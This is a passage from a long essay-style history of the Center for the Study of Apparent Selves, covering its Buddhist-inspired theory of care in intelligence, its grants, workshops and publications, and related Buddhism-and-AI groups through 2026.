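The answer is partly convincing, since a good teacher needs to know what each student could become, while a guard can hold prisoners without knowing this about them. But it conflicts with the rest of the theory, whose basic example of intelligence is a system that maintains a target state despite outside disturbances. Māra fits this description, because if bodhisattvas keep inventing new routes to awakening, he must find and block every one. Even if Māra does need less intelligence, that would be a reason for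 concern, because it would make malice easier to build than benevolence.

An intelligent system could also be indifferent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A chess engine can beat every human player even though its only goal is to win at chess. Doctor and colleagues could reply that the engine is skilled in only one narrow domain, but that reply wouldn't apply to a general planner that used its skills in every field to enrich one person.

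The Center's closest example to this case is a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone for pleasure. The Center considers the tyrant's mind narrow because personal desires are limited and predictable. But a narrow goal can require wide knowledge, since the tyrant has to understand how each person might resist.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, allow for such cases more readily. They start from a definition attributed to the psychologist William James, in which intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. By that standard, a system with one dull goal is highly intelligent if it can find many ways to reach it. They cite the 2022 paper for the "radius of care", but treat this radius as one of several dimensions of the light cone and note that these dimensions "do not necessarily co-vary". A honey bee, for instance, may navigate over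 a large area but look only a short way into the future.

This allows for a system with great skill and a small radius of care. Levin co-wrote both papers, so the change matters, although he and Pezzulo still describe a feedback between intelligence and care. Their perspective paper contains no new experiments, but it proposes tests that would rate organisms and machines on flexibility, autonomy and the ability to take on new kinds of problem. The tests don't measure care, so someone would have to add it before they could be used to assess the Center's claim.

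Recent AI is evidence against the strong version of that claim. In 2022 Doctor and colleagues suggested that truly revolutionary advances, such as AGI, might require care. In 2025 Laukkonen and colleagues described AI as approaching or passing human performance on many benchmarks. Pezzulo and Levin describe the usual route to advancing AI as larger generative models and more data, and wider care plays no obvious part in that. The essay *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* discusses a description of AI as indifferent to what it thinks and does. If that description is accurate, AI has already gained these capabilities without care.

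The 2022 paper suggests counting the people who maintain an AI system as part of it, so that the care could be theirs. The theory would still hold, but a machine could then become very capable without itself caring about anyone.

### Later work that uses the idea

Laukkonen and colleagues came closest to running an experiment. They cite the 2022 paper as one source for "boundless care", which they combine with mindfulness, emptiness and non-duality (loosening the boundary between self and other). They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to reflect on these principles before testing it on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. The prompts improved its results, especially when combined.

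Such a prompt is a little like a vow, since it states a commitment and leaves the underlying model unchanged. The result suggests that stating a commitment can change behaviour immediately. But AILuminate measures safety, so the test doesn't show that care made the model more intelligent. It also doesn't show that the model cared, since a system can follow an instruction to sound caring.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, cite the 2022 paper on care for oneself and others but give care a different origin. Their agent is part of its environment, so the environment can damage it, and it drifts towards death unless it acts. It needs to keep itself going, and it does this better with what researchers call empowerment, meaning influence over its own future states. A dead agent has no influence, so an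 agent that seeks empowerment will tend to avoid death. Helping others to survive may then become a way of extending its striving beyond its own lifetime.

Unlike a gap between present and target states alone, this account explains why anything would matter to a machine. It also suggests that software that can't be damaged might never care. But an agent that seeks control over its future may gain it at other people's expense, and Laukkonen and colleagues list power-seeking among the main problems of alignment. Christov-Moore and colleagues express their ideas in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. The researchers plan simulations to study how these drives interact, which could show whether the agents come to care for others or simply compete.

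The non-academic essay *Engineering Compassion* uses the Center's definitions to sketch a computational account of compassion. It treats stress as prediction error, which programmers already know how to calculate. This works only if goals count as a kind of prediction, because a patient who correctly expects a painful night is under stress but has made no error in the ordinary sense.

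## What the Center set out to do and what it has done

The Center is best known for its theory of care, but it first promised to write an "academically rigorous translational handbook" with a grant that began in March 2020. Templeton World Charity Foundation expected the handbook to pair key Buddhist concepts with practical AI issues such as moral decisions, unexpected consequences and human flourishing. Doctor's team would then communicate and test the resulting model through workshops and publications.

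"Translational" probably means what it does in medicine, where translational research applies laboratory findings to patient care. An entry might have begun with no-self, for example, and ended with advice on whether a chatbot should talk about itself as if it were a person.

### The webinar of November 2020

The Center's first known public event was the webinar of 17 and 18 November 2020, with the four original members as the panel. Each session lasted ninety minutes and began at 20:45 in Nepal, which was morning in Montreal and San Francisco and midnight in Japan. Admission was free, and Rangjung Yeshe Institute offered translation into Chinese, German, Nepali, Russian and Spanish.

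The theme was emptiness, the teaching that nothing exists independently of other things. People want stability to feel safe, and emptiness seems to take it away. The Institute answered that the teaching also supports compassion, because it shows how much people depend on each other. It added that researchers in AI and cognitive science often assume things are stable and permanent, even though they repeatedly encounter interdependence in their work.

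The step from interdependence to compassion needs more argument than this. Two rival companies may depend on the same supplier, for example, and each may respond by trying to buy up the whole stock. The audience could raise such objections at the end of each session, but no recording or account of the discussion has surfaced, so there is no sign that the webinar tested the Center's ideas as well as presenting them.

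### A wider aim and a workshop in Nepal

In 2020 the Institute said the Center would explain what Buddhism and AI can learn from each other. By the second grant, in August 2022, the subject had grown to include "biological, artificial, and hybrid intelligences". When the Institute later welcomed Doctor as Principal, it described the Center as working between Buddhism and "the sciences of life and information". Mandalas' *About Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*, an undated summary by an outside website, also describes the Center as beginning with Buddhism and AI and later adding developmental and evolutionary biology.

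Levin's arrival probably explains most of this change. The 2022 paper relied on his work on cells, and a theory that covers every system with goals applies to more than computers. The aim kept growing, and by November 2024 the members hoped to promote human flourishing in health, education, peacebuilding and care for the biosystem. 84000 now describes the Center as addressing "the deepest questions of life and progress". Progress on those questions is much harder to check than whether a group has written a handbook.

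The second grant paid for a workshop in Nepal. Doctor's team planned to invite leading figures from biology, psychology, medicine, Buddhism and the information and cognitive sciences. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation, they were to "describe, critique, and model caring intelligences" and to produce models, videos, stories and reports.

The team scheduled the workshop to coincide with the foundation's first conference on human flourishing, a free online event on 29 and 30 November 2022 (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *First Annual Global Scientific Conference on Human Flourishing*, 2022). The Institute has since confirmed that a workshop took place in Nepal in 2022, presumably this one, but the workshop's exact dates and participants are unknown. Its one known result is the essay collection *Insights*, which the Center announced much later.

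### The article of March 2023

On 23 March 2023 the funder published *What Buddhism Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Doctor and Brie Linkenhoker, the founder of Worldview Studio, a collective of scientists, designers and multimedia producers. Doctor and Linkenhoker argue that the sense of being a single, enduring self is the root of many human problems, so developers should think hard before giving one to a machine. They suggest that intelligence could instead grow without any single centre.

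They also claim that efforts to improve AI and align it with human objectives mostly aim at "engendering a sense of self" in the network. This describes alignment work poorly. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, is trying to change what the model does and may have no view about whether it has a self.

About halfway through, the article turns to what all this means in practice, the question the handbook was supposed to answer. It offers mainly further questions. Is it defensible to build an agent that can feel pain or loneliness? How should people relate to an artificial caregiver, or to a computer responsible for the comfort of someone who is dying? Should they laugh when a computer tells a joke? These are good questions for a general reader, but a team building an artificial caregiver would learn little from the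 article about how to build it.

### The bodhisattva agent and the events of June 2024

The third grant, which began in July 2023, had the most ambitious aim, the bodhisattva-like AI agent. The Center also planned a first gathering of AI researchers and Buddhist teachers, a period of intense collaboration and a final meeting in the Himalayas. Templeton World Charity Foundation expected the final meeting to lead to a collected volume or a special issue of a journal. The plans also included storytelling for the technology industry and the general public.

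At least one meeting took place. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Humans or AI*, published on 27 June 2024, mentions a "recent workshop" at Namo Buddha, a pilgrimage site in the hills outside Kathmandu, where members of the Center discussed whether humans or AI are more trustworthy. The grant ended the day after publication, so the workshop may have been the planned Himalayan meeting. The foundation did not date the workshop or name the members who attended.

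The article accompanies a video in which Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche, speaking from Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace, discusses the question. He says an intelligence with "kindness at heart" is beneficial, whether it is human or machine. He praises technology for making travel easier and improving medicine, but warns that people who use AI out of greed could widen the gap between rich and poor. He wants religious leaders, politicians and scientists to discuss the dangers together.

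Kindness is only part of trustworthiness, however. A patient with a broken leg may reasonably trust a cold doctor who reads X-rays accurately, but not a kind one who misreads them. The video works better as moral advice to the people who build and use AI than as an answer to the question in its title. Rangjung Yeshe Institute also publicised the question in *The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS)*, a short notice that refers readers to the Center's website.

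The foundation's article also introduces Chökyi Nyima as a member of the Center's advisory board. This is the only known reference to such a board, and no other members have been named. As the Institute's founder and Doctor's teacher, he adds religious authority but little independent oversight.

Doctor was also due to speak in Taipei that month, at the Woodenfish Foundation's conference on Buddhism, consciousness and AI. Buddhistdoor Global gave the dates as 21 to 23 June without a year, but it was almost certainly 2024. Doctor's preview of the talk links to the Center's 2023 paper and was archived in September 2024, and 21 to 23 June ran from Friday to Sunday in 2024 but fell midweek in 2023. In the preview, he called his reflections "preliminary" and hoped they would contribute to developing bodhisattva-like intelligence in "conceptual, mathematical, and practical terms". The Center has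 published a good deal of conceptual work, but no working agent from the project has appeared publicly, and neither has the special issue.

### *Insights* and the missing handbook

Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche worked with the Center's scholars on *Insights*, a collection of short essays that explain scientific discoveries to religious leaders. The essays cover subjects such as artificial minds, diverse intelligence and the merging of technology with biology. The collection is available in English and Tibetan, and the Center plans to add more languages. Rangjung Yeshe Institute calls it a "living compendium" and invites scholars in AI, biology, cognitive science, psychology, philosophy and religion to contribute.

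The Institute's undated announcement calls Doctor the Principal, a post he took up in 2024. *Insights* therefore seems to have come out in 2024 or later, at least a year after the workshop where it began.

The Institute also calls *Insights* the Center's "first publication", although the papers in *Entropy* and *BioSystems* appeared in 2022 and 2023. The Institute may have meant the first work the Center issued itself, since the papers came out in journals under their authors' names.

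Either way, calling *Insights* the Center's first publication suggests that the handbook had not already come out. The funder, Templeton World Charity Foundation, also lists only one resource from the first grant, the abstract of the 2022 paper. The handbook most likely never appeared, though an unpublished draft may exist.

*Insights* doesn't really replace the handbook, which was meant to bring Buddhist ideas to people dealing with AI. *Insights* brings science to religious leaders. It could help a monk who wants to know what biologists mean by a thinking cell, but an engineer who wants to know what no-self implies for a design would need the handbook. *Insights* also began at a workshop that the second grant probably paid for, after the handbook's funding had ended. It is closer to the "collected volume" that the third grant was supposed to produce, although it was under way before that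 grant began.

The 2022 paper is the better candidate for a replacement. It connects Buddhist concepts with AI, and the funder lists it as a result of the right grant. But it develops a single theory at length, and a reader can't look up a practical problem in it as they could in a handbook. The Center may have found the theory more interesting once Levin joined the work. That would be normal in research, and the theory has probably attracted more attention than a handbook would have.

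### The symposium of November 2024

The best-documented event that the Center supported is the Institute's symposium in Kathmandu. Its subject was the "scholar-practitioner" (someone who both studies and practises Buddhism) in the age of AI. Rangjung Yeshe Institute posted recordings of both days. The programme listed seven members of the Center, including Levin and the two newcomers, for a roundtable called "The Study of Apparent Selves".

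John Dunne, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave a talk on the Center's proposal for a "Bodhisattva AI". According to Rangjung Yeshe Institute, he planned to explain the theory and then ask questions that highlight its difficulties. The talk is the closest the Center has come to the public testing it promised in 2020. Dunne was a friendly examiner, since he is an academic adviser to the Institute, but he could still have found mistakes.

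Another talk came close to what an entry in the handbook might have been. Nadav Amir, a neuroscientist at Princeton, started from a problem in reinforcement learning, where designers usually decide in advance which features of a situation an agent should track. People seem instead to pick out features according to their needs. A hungry person sorts the objects in a room by whether they are edible, and a cold person sorts them by whether they give heat. Amir let the agent's goals determine its categories, using the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti's idea that what is real is what can serve a purpose. Experiences that are equally good for a goal count as the same state. This applies one Buddhist concept to one technical problem, and a programmer could try it out. But the work was Amir's, and the Center's part was to sponsor the symposium.

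### 2025 and 2026

The Center itself is not known to have held an event, run a course or published anything in 2025 or 2026. Mandalas describes it as a hub for teaching as well as research, but no course under its name is known from any year.

Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future*, from late 2025, describes the Center as an active research institute and Doctor as its founder and director. Doctor told the reporter that an AI trained on its own bodhisattva vow would offer a "framework for thinking of superintelligence". The grant meant to advance such an agent had ended more than a year earlier, but he still spoke of it as a possibility.

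Other organisations were responsible for much of the activity around Buddhism and AI in these years. At 84000's workshop in San Francisco on 26 and 27 July 2025, AI researchers and Buddhist scholars discussed how to reduce harm and bias in AI systems, bring Buddhist ideas into training, and set up working groups. The Doctor in 84000's *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics* is Andreas Doctor, the project's editorial director, not Thomas Doctor. Thomas may have helped prepare the workshop as 84000's AI consultant, but 84000 mentions neither him nor the Center in its account.

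The Buddhism and AI Initiative is also separate from the Center. Chris Scammell, a former chief operating officer of the AI safety company Conjecture, co-founded it and launched it publicly in August 2025. Its initial money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. None of the Initiative's five core members is known to belong to the Center, though one, the philosopher Peter Hershock, was on the programme of the 2024 symposium. The Initiative began by mapping existing work on Buddhism and AI, and hopes to fund projects later.

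Its founder's priorities also differ from Doctor's. Scammell told Religion News Service that he was unsure whether building an enlightened superintelligence is the way to a better future, and that he would rather help many people understand the problem and contribute. Hershock is closer to Doctor on one point, since he thinks aligning AI with current human interests would be a disaster.

A third group has taken up testing. Around thirty AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners met in London in 2025 through a new network called Wisdom & AI, which includes several co-authors of the paper by Laukkonen and colleagues. Scammell reports in *Emptiness and Emerging AI* that they discussed how to measure wisdom in a language model. One suggestion was to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see whether it responds angrily or breaks character. Fionn Inglis, one of the network's organisers,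 hoped to release a simple prototype. Such a test could also help the Center, which has published no way of telling whether a machine is anything like a bodhisattva.

In July 2026 discussion of Buddhism and AI returned to the Center's own Buddhist circle, with a four-day summit at the Gomde retreat centre in Austria. Buddhistdoor Global's *Buddhist Scholars and Technologists to Gather in Austria for July Conference* names three organisers: Gomde's German-Austrian branch, Dharma Gate Buddhist College and the research centre of the Italian Buddhist Union. University of Dundee's *From Kathmandu to Kremsegg* (2026) confirms that the summit took place from 9 to 12 July. At least seven of the speakers listed in Dharma Sun's *Buddhism and AI Collaborative Summit* had also been on the programme in Kathmandu in 2024, including Dunne, Amir and the Center's Paul Colognese. Thomas Doctor is not listed,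 but the list is incomplete.
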